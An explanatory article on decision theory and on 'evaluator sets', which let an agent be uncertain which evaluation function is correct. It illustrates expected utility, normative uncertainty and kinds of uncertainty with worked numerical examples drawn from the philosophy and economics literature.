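# Evaluator sets in decision theory: treating one's own evaluation function as uncertain

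## Expected utility and the function that scores outcomes

Decision theory is the study of how an agent's beliefs and values should fit together, and of what the agent should choose given them. In its orthodox version, expected utility theory, a choice depends on how likely the agent thinks each possible state of the world is and on an evaluation function, which gives each possible outcome a number for how good it is. For each option, the agent multiplies each outcome's number by the likelihood of getting that outcome and adds up the results, then picks the option with the highest total. The theory is normative, meaning that it concerns how people should choose, so experiments in which they choose otherwise do not directly refute it.

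Most work in decision theory deals with agents who don't know what will happen. It usually assumes that there is one evaluation function and that the agent already has it. A smaller body of work considers an agent who has several candidate functions (an evaluator set) and doesn't know which is correct. This work uses many of the standard theory's methods.

### Acts, states and consequences

In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published in 1954), the statistician Leonard Savage broke decisions down into states, consequences and acts. States are the features of the world that the agent can't control. Consequences (or outcomes) are whatever might happen that the agent cares about. Formally, an act is a function that assigns a consequence to every state.

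In *Decision Theory with a Human Face* (2015), the philosopher Richard Bradley describes someone who can walk to an appointment or take a bus. Walking will get her there a little late. The bus will get her there early if traffic is light and very late if it is heavy. Her credence in heavy traffic, meaning her degree of belief on a scale from 0 to 1, is 0.5. The numbers she attaches to the consequences are utilities.

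| | Heavy traffic (0.5) | Light traffic (0.5) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the bus | Late, pays for a ticket: −2 | Early, pays for a ticket: 1 | −0.5 |
| Walk | A little late, no ticket: −1 | A little late, no ticket: −1 | −1 |

The bus comes to (0.5 × −2) + (0.5 × 1) = −0.5, which beats −1, so she should take the bus. In general, where f is an act, f(s) is its consequence in state s, P is the agent's credence function and u is the utility function:

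EU(f) = Σ P(s) × u(f(s)), summed over all the states s.

If her credence in heavy traffic rises to two-thirds, the two options tie, and above that she should walk. The answer is just as sensitive to u. If the credences stay at one-half but −4 is the right number for arriving very late, because lateness matters more than she had thought, the bus comes to −1.5 and she should walk.

Savage's framework imposes stricter conditions than the table suggests. As Bradley sets them out, the state must determine what each act leads to, the probability of a state must not depend on the act, and the value of a consequence must not depend on the state in which it occurs. Ordinary descriptions of a decision easily break these conditions. Someone deciding on health insurance might list "reduced income" as a consequence, but money can be worth more to a sick person who has to pay for help, or less to one who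 can no longer enjoy it. The usual solution is to describe consequences in more detail, here by including the person's health.

The repair creates a problem for Savage's proof, which requires preferences over every possible assignment of consequences to states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of the consequence "I drink lemonade this weekend in hot weather". If this counts as a consequence, some act must yield it even in states where the weather is cold.

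In return, Savage could derive both P and u from preferences alone. His derivation of credences starts from the observation that if someone would rather stake a prize on heads than the same prize on tails, she presumably thinks heads more likely. Savage proved that when an agent's preferences satisfy his axioms, exactly one probability function fits them, together with a utility function that is unique up to a choice of zero and unit.

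### What the utility numbers represent

Frank Ramsey in 1926, and then John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, used lotteries to measure strength of preference. Suppose a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. From her ranking alone, we can't tell whether she finds Bangkok nearly as good as Cardiff or barely better than Amsterdam. We can offer her a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam and adjust the odds until she is indifferent between the lottery and a sure trip to Bangkok. If she is indifferent when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, Bangkok is three-quarters of the way up the scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff, so setting u(Amsterdam) = 0 and u(Cardiff) = 1 gives u(Bangkok) = 0.75.

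This procedure presupposes that she values lotteries by their expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern replaced that presupposition with four conditions on her preferences:

- Completeness: she can compare any two lotteries.
- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good as B.
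- Independence: if B is at least as good as A, then swapping A for B inside a larger lottery, with everything else held fixed, never makes that lottery worse.

Their theorem is that preferences over lotteries meet these conditions if and only if there is a function u such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected u. So u represents her preferences, meaning that anyone who knew u could work out how she ranks every lottery. She need not have u in mind when she chooses.

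Of the four conditions, Independence has the most famous counterexample, devised by the French economist Maurice Allais. People choose between two options whose payoffs depend on which of 100 numbered tickets is drawn. In the first choice, one option pays $2,400 whatever the ticket, and the other pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,500 on tickets 2–34 and $2,400 on tickets 35–100. Many people take the sure $2,400. The second choice is the same except that tickets 35–100 pay nothing under either option, and many of the same people now choose the option that could pay $2,500. No utility function over these sums of money reproduces both choices. One can call these choices irrational, give up Independence, or redescribe the outcomes (winning nothing after turning down a certain $2,400 may be worse than simply winning nothing). The dispute remains open, and what follows assumes the four conditions.

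The theorem does not single out one function. Multiply u by a positive number and add a constant, and the result ranks every gamble just as before. Mathematicians call this a positive affine transformation. The traveller's u and a second function u′ = 4u + 1 look quite different:

| Option | u | u′ = 4u + 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam for sure | 0 | 1 |
| Even chance of Amsterdam or Cardiff | 0.5 | 3 |
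| Bangkok for sure | 0.75 | 4 |
| Even chance of Bangkok or Cardiff | 0.875 | 4.5 |
| Cardiff for sure | 1 | 5 |

The order is the same in both columns and would stay the same if any gamble were added to the table. Because the probabilities in a gamble sum to 1, the expectation of au + b is a times the expectation of u, plus b. If a > 0, the gamble with the larger expectation under u also has the larger expectation under au + b.

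Other transformations change some preferences between lotteries, even when they keep the sure outcomes in order. Squaring u leaves Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1 but moves Bangkok from 0.75 to 0.5625. The lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff still has an expected value of 0.75, so an agent who maximised the expectation of the squared function would choose the lottery over Bangkok, although the traveller is indifferent between them.

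This means that ratios of utility differences carry information, while the zero point and the size of the unit do not. The step from Amsterdam to Bangkok is three times the step from Bangkok to Cardiff on both scales (0.75 against 0.25, and 3 against 1). It also means that the preferences of two people give no basis for comparing their utilities. Both might rank every lottery over the three cities identically, even if the cities range from torment to a dream come true for one person and from bad to quite bad for the other. The same problem arises for a single agent who takes two evaluation functions seriously, since the theorem does not put them on a common scale.

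### Jeffrey's framework

In 1965 the philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a theory that drops Savage's division between what an agent has beliefs about and what she has desires about. In Bradley's example, rain is a state of the world for a farmer but a consequence for a shaman with a rain dance. Jeffrey treated acts, states and consequences alike as propositions, which can be true or false. Every proposition the agent considers possible has a probability and a desirability, which is how welcome it would be for the proposition to be true. An act is a proposition that the agent can make true at will.

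The desirability of a proposition p is an average over the different ways p could be true. Divide p into mutually exclusive cases p₁, p₂, and so on, which together cover it. Then

Des(p) = Σ Des(pᵢ) × P(pᵢ | p),

where P(pᵢ | p) is the probability of that case given p. Take someone who enjoys smoking and is wondering whether to quit, with invented numbers. A long life has desirability 10 if she smokes and 9 if she quits, and a short life has 2 if she smokes and 1 if she quits. Smoking is better by one point however long she lives. But suppose that her chance of a long life is 0.5 if she smokes and 0.8 if she quits. Smoking then comes to 5 + 1 = 6 and quitting to 7.2 + 0.2 = 7.4, so she should quit. Savage's theory can't use length of life as a state in this problem, because it depends on the act. She would have to recast the states as something like her body's propensity to react to smoke.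 Jeffrey's formula takes the problem as she sees it. (Causal decision theorists accept that probabilities may depend on acts but object to Jeffrey's use of ordinary conditional probability, since an act can be evidence for something it does nothing to cause.)

Each pᵢ in the formula can itself be an uncertain prospect that divides further, so the division never has to end in ultimate outcomes. There is therefore no separate category of "expected" desirability.

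Jeffrey's theory is more flexible, but its theorem is weaker. The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved that preferences meeting suitable conditions fit some pair of probability and desirability functions. In general, though, more than one pair fits, and two of the probability functions may differ on which of two propositions is more likely. Desirability is also not always unique up to a positive affine transformation. This troubles people, including many economists, who think preferences are the only evidence of what someone believes. Others see no reason why preferences alone should determine beliefs. Adding conditions directly on belief restores uniqueness, as does extending the theory to conditional statements, which Bradley did.

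### Where the theory assumes one settled function

In Savage's formula, P assigns probabilities to states of the world, but nothing assigns a probability to u being the right function. Bradley makes this complaint about Bayesian decision theory in general, which includes Savage's and Jeffrey's theories. He considers it essentially correct for agents who have reached a judgement on everything relevant, but objects that it lets them be uncertain only about the state of the world, not about how valuable the consequences are.

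Expected utility theory assumes at several points that an agent's evaluation function is settled, and the completeness condition is one of them. An agent who can compare every pair of options has, in effect, already made up her mind about value, and it is far from obvious that rationality requires this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the doubt with the question of whether anyone must be able to rank two more people becoming literate against two more people reaching the age of sixty. Many philosophers hold that preferences may have gaps, provided the gaps could be filled without violating the other conditions. But they typically describe an agent who lacks a verdict, rather than one who has two candidate verdicts and some credence in each.

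Savage's axiom of State Neutrality requires that learning which state is actual leave the ranking of consequences unchanged. Suppose someone represented doubt about value by treating "pleasure is all that matters" and "achievement matters too" as two states of the world. The ranking of consequences would then change from one state to the other, violating the axiom, unless she also included the correct theory of value in the description of each consequence.

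Learning likewise revises P. The standard rule, conditionalisation, replaces the agent's old credences with her old credences conditional on what she has found out. In Savage's theory u stays fixed, so expected utilities change only because the probabilities do. In Jeffrey's theory the desirability of rain can change with the news, since it is an average over the kinds of rain there might be, but one desirability function still describes the agent at any given time.

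The theorems allow u, 4u + 1 and countless other functions to represent the traveller. These functions all rank gambles the same way, so she doesn't need to choose between them. Rival views of what is good, however, will usually rank some gambles differently, and then no positive affine transformation turns one view's evaluation function into the other's.

### Two readings of "utility"

Whether it makes sense to doubt one's utility function depends on what the function is supposed to measure. The philosopher John Broome, in *Lessons from economics*, complains that economists use "utility" for two things. In the theory of consumer behaviour and in game theory, utility is the value of a function that represents a person's preferences, so by definition one thing has more utility for her than another if and only if she prefers it. In economists' ethical work, where they combine people's utilities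 to judge a policy, the word means how well off people are. Utility in this second sense measures goodness for a person, though one can also ask how good an outcome is overall.

The two readings can differ even for someone who always prefers what is better for her. Let w be how good an outcome is for her. Treating her von Neumann–Morgenstern utility u as a measure of her good assumes that u = aw + b for some constants a > 0 and b. Broome calls this Bernoulli's Hypothesis, after Daniel Bernoulli, whose 1738 work appears to assume it. It rules out the possibility that risk to her good is itself bad for her. Suppose, as Broome does, that the goodness of a day is the number of hours she spends thinking through deep problems in philosophy. Under Bernoulli's Hypothesis, one hour for certain is exactly as good as an even chance of two hours or none. If u is instead the square root of w, the certain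 hour has an expected utility of 1 and the gamble about 0.71, so she should prefer the certain hour. Her preferences satisfy all four von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions in both cases.

Economists disagreed about this early on. Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1951 that one could just as well use the square of the von Neumann–Morgenstern scale and describe a person as maximising the expected square root of her "utility". He thought the original scale was convenient for stating laws of rational behaviour but had no special ethical standing. John Harsanyi replied in 1975 that the scale expresses how much importance people attach to their various goals, so it belongs in ethics. Broome finds that reply weak because it relies on the everyday connotations of a technical word, though he adds that Harsanyi's own work supplies a much better argument. Arrow seems right on the narrow point, because the theorem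 starts from preferences alone and connecting its scale to goodness requires a further premise.

If the utility function represents an agent's preferences, it is accurate when it fits them, which leaves little to be uncertain about. An observer could get the function wrong, and so could the agent if she knows herself badly, but either would be making a mistake about what she prefers. If the function instead measures how good outcomes are, it can fit her preferences perfectly and still be wrong, because her preferences can be mistaken.

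Bradley takes a position between these two. He treats utilities as the agent's own judgements and doesn't require objective utilities for them to match. But he notes that someone working out what to do is asking whether one consequence really is preferable to another, not describing her own state of mind, and that her answer can be better or worse. He distinguishes this view from what he calls Ethical Subjectivism, on which utilities merely express tastes and need only be consistent. An Ethical Subjectivist has no reason to ask which evaluation function is correct, at least once every outcome is fully described. For nearly everyone else it is a real question, and having consistent preferences isn't enough to answer it, since two people with opposite views of what is good can each satisfy every axiom.

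## What an evaluator set is

A person can take seriously two opposed views of what is good without being sure of either. An evaluator set describes her by listing every evaluation function she thinks might be correct. The name is just a descriptive label for a structure that economists, computer scientists and philosophers have all used, under different names and for different kinds of doubt.

### The three parts

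The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) divides expected utility theory into a utility function, a probability function and a norm for combining them. An agent with several evaluators needs something similar:

- Evaluators, v₁ to vₙ. Each one gives every option a number for how good it is.
- Weights, p₁ to pₙ, which fix how much each evaluator counts. They may be the agent's credences that the evaluators are correct, in which case they add up to 1.
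- A rule that turns the evaluators' numbers, and the weights if there are any, into a choice.

The weights are optional because an agent may have no idea how likely each evaluator is to be correct, and some rules don't need to know. (She could pick the option whose lowest number is highest, for instance.) The most popular rule does need them. It tells her to maximise expected value across evaluators, where the expected value of an option a is

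EV(a) = Σ pᵢ × vᵢ(a), summed over all the evaluators.

Suppose a doctor has three job offers: a research post (A), a village practice near her family (B), and a post in a mid-sized town (C). She knows what her life would be like in each, but not whether achievement or belonging makes such a life good. Her credence is 0.6 in the achievement evaluator and 0.4 in the belonging evaluator.

| Option | Achievement, v₁ (0.6) | Belonging, v₂ (0.4) | Expected value |
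|---|---|---|---|
| A: research post | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| B: village practice | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| C: post in a town | 7 | 7 | 7 |

C scores (0.6 × 7) + (0.4 × 7) = 7, the highest weighted total, so she chooses it. If she were certain of either evaluator, she would turn C down, because neither ranks it first.

This result doesn't depend much on her exact credences. If p is her credence in the achievement evaluator, A is worth 10p, B is worth 10(1 − p), and C is worth 7 whatever p is. So C is best whenever p is between 0.3 and 0.7, and at 0.8 she should take the research post. But C has to be a fairly good compromise. If both evaluators gave it only 5, the research post would be best, with a value of 6.

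### Adding doubt about outcomes

Usually an agent is also unsure what her options will lead to. Suppose the research post depends on a grant that the doctor has a 0.8 chance of winning. Without the grant she would work on other people's projects, which the achievement evaluator rates at 2, and the belonging evaluator gives the post 0 either way. Write a(x) for the probability that option a leads to outcome x. The formula becomes a double sum:

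EV(a) = Σᵢ Σₓ pᵢ × a(x) × vᵢ(x).

Only two of the four combinations of evaluator and outcome contribute to the total for the research post. Achievement with the grant adds 0.6 × 0.8 × 10 = 4.8, and achievement without it adds 0.6 × 0.2 × 2 = 0.24, for a total of 5.04. Multiplying pᵢ by a(x) assumes her chance of the grant is the same whichever evaluator is correct.

*Decision Under Normative Uncertainty* (Dietrich and Jabarian, 2021) sets out this framework in general form. It calls the evaluators "valuations" and the overall number for an option its "meta-value". It also shows that "expected value" is ambiguous when both kinds of doubt are present. The double sum averages the values of outcomes, but an evaluator may give a gamble less than the average value of its outcomes. Broome's philosopher, who prefers one certain hour of deep thought to an even chance of two hours or none, might accept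 such an evaluator. An evaluator is "of vNM type" (after von Neumann and Morgenstern) if its number for a gamble always equals the expected value of the outcome.

In their example, an agent divides her credence evenly between two evaluators that are both averse to risk. One option has a single sure outcome, which is worth 4 on one evaluator and 0 on the other. The other option is a coin toss between an outcome that both evaluators put at 4 and an outcome that both put at 0. Since the evaluators penalise risk, both give the coin toss 1, although its average is 2. Dietrich and Jabarian describe four ways to take the expectation:

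| Version | What the evaluators assess | Sure outcome, disputed value | Coin toss, agreed values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | The option | 2 | 1 |
| Ex-post | Each outcome | 2 | 2 |
| Ex-ante | The overall chances of ending up with 4 or 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Reverse | The chances of 4 or 0 that remain once the outcome is known | 1 | 2 |

Either option gives the agent an even chance of ending up with 4 or 0. Both evaluators value such a prospect at 1, so the ex-ante version assigns 1 to each option, wherever the risk comes from. The standard version penalises only risk about outcomes, the reverse version penalises only risk about which evaluator is correct, and the ex-post version, which is the double sum above, penalises neither. Dietrich and Jabarian say that the existing literature had taken the standard version for granted.

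They prove that all the versions agree if and only if every evaluator the agent has some credence in is of vNM type. When all the evaluators are of that type, each version averages the same numbers, and averaging in stages gives the same result as averaging all at once. If the agent has any credence in an evaluator of another type, that evaluator assigns some option a number that differs from the expected value of the option's outcome, and two of the versions will disagree about that option. Few people, if any, are certain that the correct evaluator is of vNM type, so the choice of version can matter for nearly everyone. To keep the doctor's example simple, we can assume that her evaluators are all of vNM type.

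### What different authors are uncertain about

The idea seems to have arisen several times independently. Dietrich and Jabarian, for example, cite none of the economics or computer science work described below, though it uses nearly the same formulas.

The economist Richard Cyert and the statistician Morris DeGroot developed a theory of adaptive utility in the 1970s and 1980s. In *Adaptive Utility* (1987), they criticize the usual theory for letting new information change a decision maker's probabilities but not her utilities, and they connect this to choices like Allais's. In their theory, the decision maker's utility function contains an unknown parameter about her own tastes, and each possible value of the parameter gives a different candidate function. In *Some Examples of Adaptive Utility* (1987), a consumer's early purchases of different goods, or different brands of the same good,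 are partly an investment in learning what she likes.

The theory attracted little attention for the next twenty years, according to Houlding (2008). *Sequential Decision Making with Adaptive Utility*, Houlding's doctoral thesis in mathematics, tries to supply the theory's missing foundations. Houlding argues that someone who accepts the traditional axioms of utility, but is initially unsure of her preferences, should maximise expected adaptive utility. This is the same as maximising expected value across evaluators, where the evaluators are the agent's possible tastes.

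In computer science, the problem was that a program had to make decisions for a user whose preferences were unknown. Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000), in *Making Rational Decisions Using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, gave the program a probability distribution over the user's possible utility functions. The program asks whichever question is most valuable given the answers so far, and stops once the expected loss from acting on its current recommendation is small enough. Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, extended the method to plan sequences of questions, because sometimes no single answer would change the decision but two or three together would.

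Boutilier's program asks the user to choose between sure outcomes and lotteries, much like the choices used to measure the traveller's utilities. The program keeps a probability distribution over the user's possible utility functions, though she may have no doubts about what she wants. It revises this distribution by Bayes' rule, allowing for wrong answers. When it has to act, it chooses the decision with the highest expected utility, averaged over the possible utility functions. In *On the Foundations of Expected Expected Utility* (2003), Boutilier calls this quantity "expected expected utility", with one expectation over outcomes and another over utility functions.

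Boutilier also identifies a weakness in the formula: its verdict depends on the scale chosen for each utility function. In the doctor's case, multiplying the belonging evaluator by 4 gives the three posts values of 0, 40 and 28. The evaluator ranks every gamble as it did before, but the village practice now has an expected value of 16, the town 15.4 and the research post 6, so the formula recommends the village. It recommended the town under the original numbers only by assuming that a point of achievement and a point of belonging are equally important. In a footnote to the earlier paper, Boutilier suggests that readers worried about this problem think of the utilities as sums of money. That may work for a program that recommends products, but it is hard to see how it would help the doctor. Dietrich and Jabarian assume that the evaluators share a scale and admit that the assumption is strong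 and debatable.

For Dietrich and Jabarian, the uncertainty is about value itself. Parents may wonder how much a child's autonomy matters even when they are certain of all the relevant facts. The evaluators may use different principles (one utilitarian, one egalitarian, one based on duties), or they may share a principle and differ only in a number, such as the rate at which they discount the future. Like many other philosophers, Dietrich and Jabarian call this normative uncertainty. Of these ideas, it is the closest to doubt about which evaluator is correct. They take no position on whether facts about value are objective, and think their framework makes sense on many views of the matter.

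A fourth approach uses no probabilities. In *Value uncertainty and value instability in decision-making*, Hermerén, Brinck and colleagues say that a person is uncertain about her values at a given time if she has several values and can't decide how to rank them, how far apart they are, or both. She might be sure that she prefers tea to coffee and coffee to wine, but undecided whether the gap between coffee and wine is bigger than the gap between tea and coffee. We can represent her as an evaluator set without weights, with one evaluator for each combination of ranking and distances that she can't rule out. Hermerén and colleagues themselves suggest that when things are difficult to compare, we may have to work with sets of preference orderings.

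They distinguish this from "moral uncertainty", which they use for doubt about which ethical theory or principles to apply. Someone who has never heard of utilitarianism or Kant can still be unsure how to rank her values. They also distinguish it from value instability, in which a person's ranking changes over time. Their main example is a three-year-old with a recurring cancer whose parents must decide whether to put her through another transplant. What seems right to people in that position may change from one day to the next, or even from hour to hour, without any change in the situation or in what they know about it. If the doctor were certain of achievement on Monday and of belonging on Tuesday, her values would be unstable, but on neither day would she be uncertain. (Whether she should give weight on Monday to the values she expects to have on Tuesday is a further question.)

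### Plural values, indecision and groups

A person can have several values but only one evaluator. A colleague of the doctor's might be sure that achievement and belonging both matter, and that achievement deserves 0.6 of the weight. She has one evaluation function, which gives the three posts scores of 6, 4 and 7, so she too takes the post in the town. An observer couldn't distinguish the two women by their choices among these posts. Boutilier's formulas show that this is quite general. Expected utility is linear in the utility function, so a program can use the average of the user's possible functions to calculate the expected utility of every decision, without considering each function separately.

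The 0.6 means something different to each of them. For the doctor it is a degree of belief, which a good argument or a year in a laboratory might change. If she became certain of the achievement evaluator, she would conclude that the town had been three points worse than the research post all along. Her colleague has no doubts about the 0.6, because for her it is how much achievement matters. The doctor could add her colleague's function to her own set as a third evaluator, since it might be correct that both goods matter.

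*Value uncertainty*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, makes a similar distinction. Its example is Dana, who values both maximising welfare and absolutely respecting people's rights. Dana may try to work out which of these she "really" values, even though she values both. The essay calls this value conflict and suggests that she might still borrow methods designed for moral uncertainty, weighting each value by how important it feels to her rather than how likely it is to be correct. In practice, it may be hard for someone to tell whether her values conflict or she is uncertain about them. One test is whether she thinks she could be wrong about one of the values, or only that she can't satisfy both.

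Uncertainty about value is also different from indecision. The doctor is uncertain about value, but she isn't undecided, because her credences and her rule pick out the town. Someone who is certain of her evaluator can still be undecided if two options come out exactly equal, or if she hasn't yet done the calculation. Being unable to compare the options is also different from a tie. If the doctor's credence in the achievement evaluator were exactly 0.7, the research post and the town would both be worth 7, and any slight improvement to the research post would make her choose it. Someone who can't compare the two lives might be no closer to a decision after the hospital offered her a better office.

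Hermerén and colleagues' definition of value uncertainty also includes cases where a person has no ranking of two things, such as a cup of coffee and a stem-cell transplant. Parents whose child needs the transplant find that choice easy, but other people may find the very idea of comparing the two alien. A person who can't rank two things may not believe that a correct ranking exists, and if she doesn't, she isn't in doubt about which evaluator is correct. The definition is therefore broader than evaluative uncertainty, although an unweighted set of rankings can represent both the lack of a ranking and doubt about which evaluator is correct.

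The formula for expected value also has the same form as a formula for combining different people's interests. John Harsanyi proved that, under certain assumptions, a society's von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function must be a weighted sum of those of its members. In one version of his argument, an impartial observer chooses for a society without knowing which member she will be, and each member's weight is her probability of being that member. Dietrich and Jabarian point out that this is close to normative uncertainty, and that Harsanyi himself wrote of "moral uncertainties" in 1975. The philosopher John Rawls thought that people choosing in ignorance of who they will be should make the worst position as good as possible. Dietrich and Jabarian note that one can reread his dispute with Harsanyi as being about which rule to use when unsure what is valuable.

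Two differences matter for the doctor. First, Harsanyi focused on an observer with an equal chance of being anyone, which gives every person the same weight. That seems fair to people, but evaluators have no claim to fair treatment, and an agent who finds one far more plausible than another has good reason to give it more weight. Second, a choice between people's interests can leave one of them worse off. Suppose the numbers in the table described a couple, one of whom cares only about achievement and the other only about belonging. If they chose the research post, the one who cares about belonging would certainly be badly off, and her partner might owe her something in return. If the doctor chooses the research post and the achievement evaluator is correct, nobody loses anything, because the 0 in the belonging column was only a mistaken estimate of how good the doctor's life would be.

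## How uncertainty about the evaluator differs from uncertainty about outcomes

The doctor has a credence of 0.8 that she will win her grant and a credence of 0.6 that achievement is what makes a life good. The formula for expected value multiplies the two, which makes them look like the same kind of uncertainty. Bradley and Drechsler (2013) argue in *Types of uncertainty* that they are different kinds, and that no single probability function can measure everything an agent is unsure about. The opposing view is that "achievement is what makes a life good" is a claim that may or may not be true, so ordinary decision theory can handle it like any other.

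### Four kinds of uncertainty

Bradley and Drechsler start from one of Savage's examples. Someone making an omelette has broken five good eggs into a bowl and has a sixth that may be rotten. She can add it to the bowl, break it into a saucer first, or throw it away. The only thing she needs to find out is whether the egg is good, because she already knows what each act would lead to in either case and how welcome that would be. This is state uncertainty. They distinguish it from three other kinds:

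- Ethical uncertainty: the agent doesn't know what value to give the consequences. A car buyer may know every specification of the latest Porsche and the latest Ferrari, but not whether speed matters more than safety or comfort. ("Ethical" here covers anything that matters to the agent, not only morality.)
- Option uncertainty: she doesn't know what an act would lead to, even given the state. An umbrella may fail to keep her dry in the rain because it has holes or because the wind turns it inside out.
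- State-space uncertainty: she doesn't know what the possible states are. Most people would have left the 2011 tsunami and nuclear meltdown in Japan out of their plans altogether.

Outcome uncertainty includes state uncertainty and option uncertainty. Ethical uncertainty is roughly the same as evaluative uncertainty, but it also includes cases where no correct values exist and the agent has to construct some.

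Two of the classification's three dimensions are the nature of the judgement and its object. The judgement may be about what is possible (modal), what is the case (empirical) or what is desirable (normative). Its object may be the actual world or what would happen if things were different. For example, if nobody ever breaks into a house, whether the alarm would have sounded is a question about a world that never existed.

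| Kind | Nature | Object | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | Empirical | The actual world | Is the sixth egg rotten? |
| Option | Empirical | What would happen if | Would the umbrella keep her dry? |
| Ethical | Normative | The actual world | Does speed matter more than safety? |
| State-space | Modal | The actual world | Has she thought of everything that might happen? |

The remaining dimension is severity. Uncertainty is mild if the agent has enough information to make a precise judgement, such as a probability of 0.3. It is severe if she can make only a partial or imprecise judgement. If she has no information on which to base a judgement, she is in a state of ignorance.

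Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 experiments are the classic illustration of severe uncertainty. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, which suggests that they think red is more likely. But most would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", which suggests that they think black is more likely. No single probability function fits both choices. Ellsberg explained them as a preference for bets with known chances. Red has a chance of exactly 1/3, while the chance of black could be anything from 0 to 2/3. Many economists and philosophers would represent someone with these preferences by a set of probability functions, one for each mixture of balls that she can't rule out.

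### What it costs to convert one kind into another

Bradley and Drechsler accept that an agent can often turn one kind of uncertainty into another, but they claim that doing so makes her uncertainty more severe. They compare it to sweeping dirt from under one part of a carpet to under another, where it makes a bigger mound.

An agent may be unsure whether taking an umbrella would keep her dry. To turn this into uncertainty about the state of the world, she could describe the states in more detail, including wind speed and the umbrella's quality. But nobody could list every relevant detail, and if the world isn't deterministic, no list would be enough. She could instead define a state as one in which she would stay dry if she took the umbrella and get wet if she left it. Each state then fixes the consequence of each act by definition, but she may have no idea what probability to give such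 a state. Or she could describe the consequence more vaguely, as having an umbrella to open in the rain, which is certain if she takes it. But how good that consequence is depends on details she hasn't listed, so she now has ethical uncertainty instead.

An agent can deal with some state-space uncertainty by adding a catch-all state for anything she hasn't thought of. She won't know how likely this state is or what her acts would lead to if it occurred. If there may also be consequences she hasn't thought of, Bradley and Drechsler see no obvious way to convert her uncertainty into another kind.

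To treat ethical uncertainty like uncertainty about outcomes, an agent has to assign probabilities to claims such as "speed matters more than safety". These are much harder to settle than factual claims about engines, and Bradley and Drechsler think that people are normally severely uncertain about them. They recommend that a severely uncertain agent work with a set of utility functions and discard any that prove untenable after experience or reflection. This is an evaluator set without weights. When ethical uncertainty is mild, they think the standard theory needs no change, because the agent's utilities will already reflect her doubts. For instance, someone who isn't sure which of two goods is better may prefer a few of each to a lot of either.

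This argument works against anyone who insists on one precise probability function, but less well against the idea that facts about value can be states of the world. Either kind of uncertainty can be mild or severe. Nobody can put a precise probability on the price of copper in thirty years, for example, and that price is plainly part of the state of the world. It is also unclear whether treating facts about value as states creates any new uncertainty about value. If the doctor can't say precisely how likely it is that achievement is what matters, she couldn't do so before we treated it as a state either.

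She may not need a precise credence. The post in the town is best for every credence in achievement between 0.3 and 0.7, so she can choose it even if she can only place her credence between 0.4 and 0.65.

### The case for treating evaluators as states

The reduction works as follows. Let an enlarged state consist of an ordinary state s together with the claim that a particular evaluator vᵢ is correct. Let the utility of an outcome x in that enlarged state be vᵢ(x). Then

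EU(a) = Σ P(s, i) × vᵢ(a(s)), summed over all the enlarged states.

For the doctor, there are four enlarged states:

| Enlarged state | Probability | Research post | Village practice | Post in a town |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant, achievement correct | 0.48 | 10 | 0 | 7 |
| No grant, achievement correct | 0.12 | 2 | 0 | 7 |
| Grant, belonging correct | 0.32 | 0 | 10 | 7 |
| No grant, belonging correct | 0.08 | 0 | 10 | 7 |
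| Expected utility | | 5.04 | 4 | 7 |

These totals equal the expected values across evaluators. Someone who saw only the numbers could not tell which rows differ in the grant and which differ in what counts as good.

There is a lot to be said for this. Decision theory has never restricted what an agent can be unsure about. People have credences about the distant past and about unproved theorems, so it would be odd to forbid credences about value. Nor is it strange for the value of an outcome to depend on the state, since money can be worth more or less to someone who is ill. And on the view that Bradley and Drechsler call Ethical Cognitivism, judgements of value express beliefs about objective normative facts. A cognitivist who wonders whether it is good that it rains is unsure about a different claim from someone who wonders whether it will rain, but she is unsure in the same way. (A theorem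 of David Lewis's threatens simple versions of this view, though philosophers disagree about how much it shows.)

The reduction can also represent a connection between the two uncertainties, which the earlier formula left out. Suppose the doctor's old supervisor told her both that the grant was safe and that achievement is what matters. If he is a good judge, both claims are more likely to be true, so her doubts about them are connected. She might then put the probability of the first row at 0.54 and those of the others at 0.06, 0.26 and 0.14. Her credence is still 0.8 that the grant is safe and 0.6 that achievement is what matters, but the research post is now worth 5.52 instead of 5.04.

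In philosophy, Riedener (2015) argues in *Maximising expected value under axiological uncertainty* that people who are unsure which axiology (theory of what is good) is true should maximise expected value. He defends this by adapting economists' theorems about state-dependent utility.

*Moral uncertainty*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, describes an uncertain agent in much the same way, with AI systems in mind. The agent has a single "meta-utility function", which takes different values in different sets of possible worlds. For instance, an agent that valued eating cake at 8 in worlds where Lee Harvey Oswald shot John F. Kennedy and at 10 in worlds where Kennedy shot Oswald would have a reason to study political history.

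The reduction has two technical limits. The first is that it leaves out any risk aversion the evaluators have, because it uses Dietrich and Jabarian's ex-post version of expected value, in which each outcome in the table is valued separately and the values are then averaged. Anyone who uses enlarged states has therefore already taken a position on risk.

The other limit is that the doctor can use Savage's formula with enlarged states but can't rely on his proof that she should. To satisfy his axiom of State Neutrality, she would have to include the correct evaluator in each consequence, as in "a research post, where achievement is what matters". The proof would then require an act that yields this consequence even in a state where achievement isn't what matters, and no such act is possible.

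### Doubt that remains when the outcomes are clear

If the omelette maker knew everything about the egg, she would have no uncertainty left. The doctor already knows what her life would be like in each of the three posts (ignoring the grant), but she still doesn't know which life is best. Similarly, the car buyer still doesn't know which car is best after she has read all the specifications.

A defender of the reduction can reply that neither of them knows everything, because there is one more fact to know, about what is good, and the enlarged states include it. If so, the doctor's doubt shows only that evaluative facts are different from ordinary ones. Bradley and Drechsler describe a non-reductive view that doesn't require a further fact of this kind. On this view, the utility someone gives to rain expresses how good she judges it would be, and she can know all the facts and still be unsure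 how good it would be. Bradley and Drechsler don't choose between the two views.

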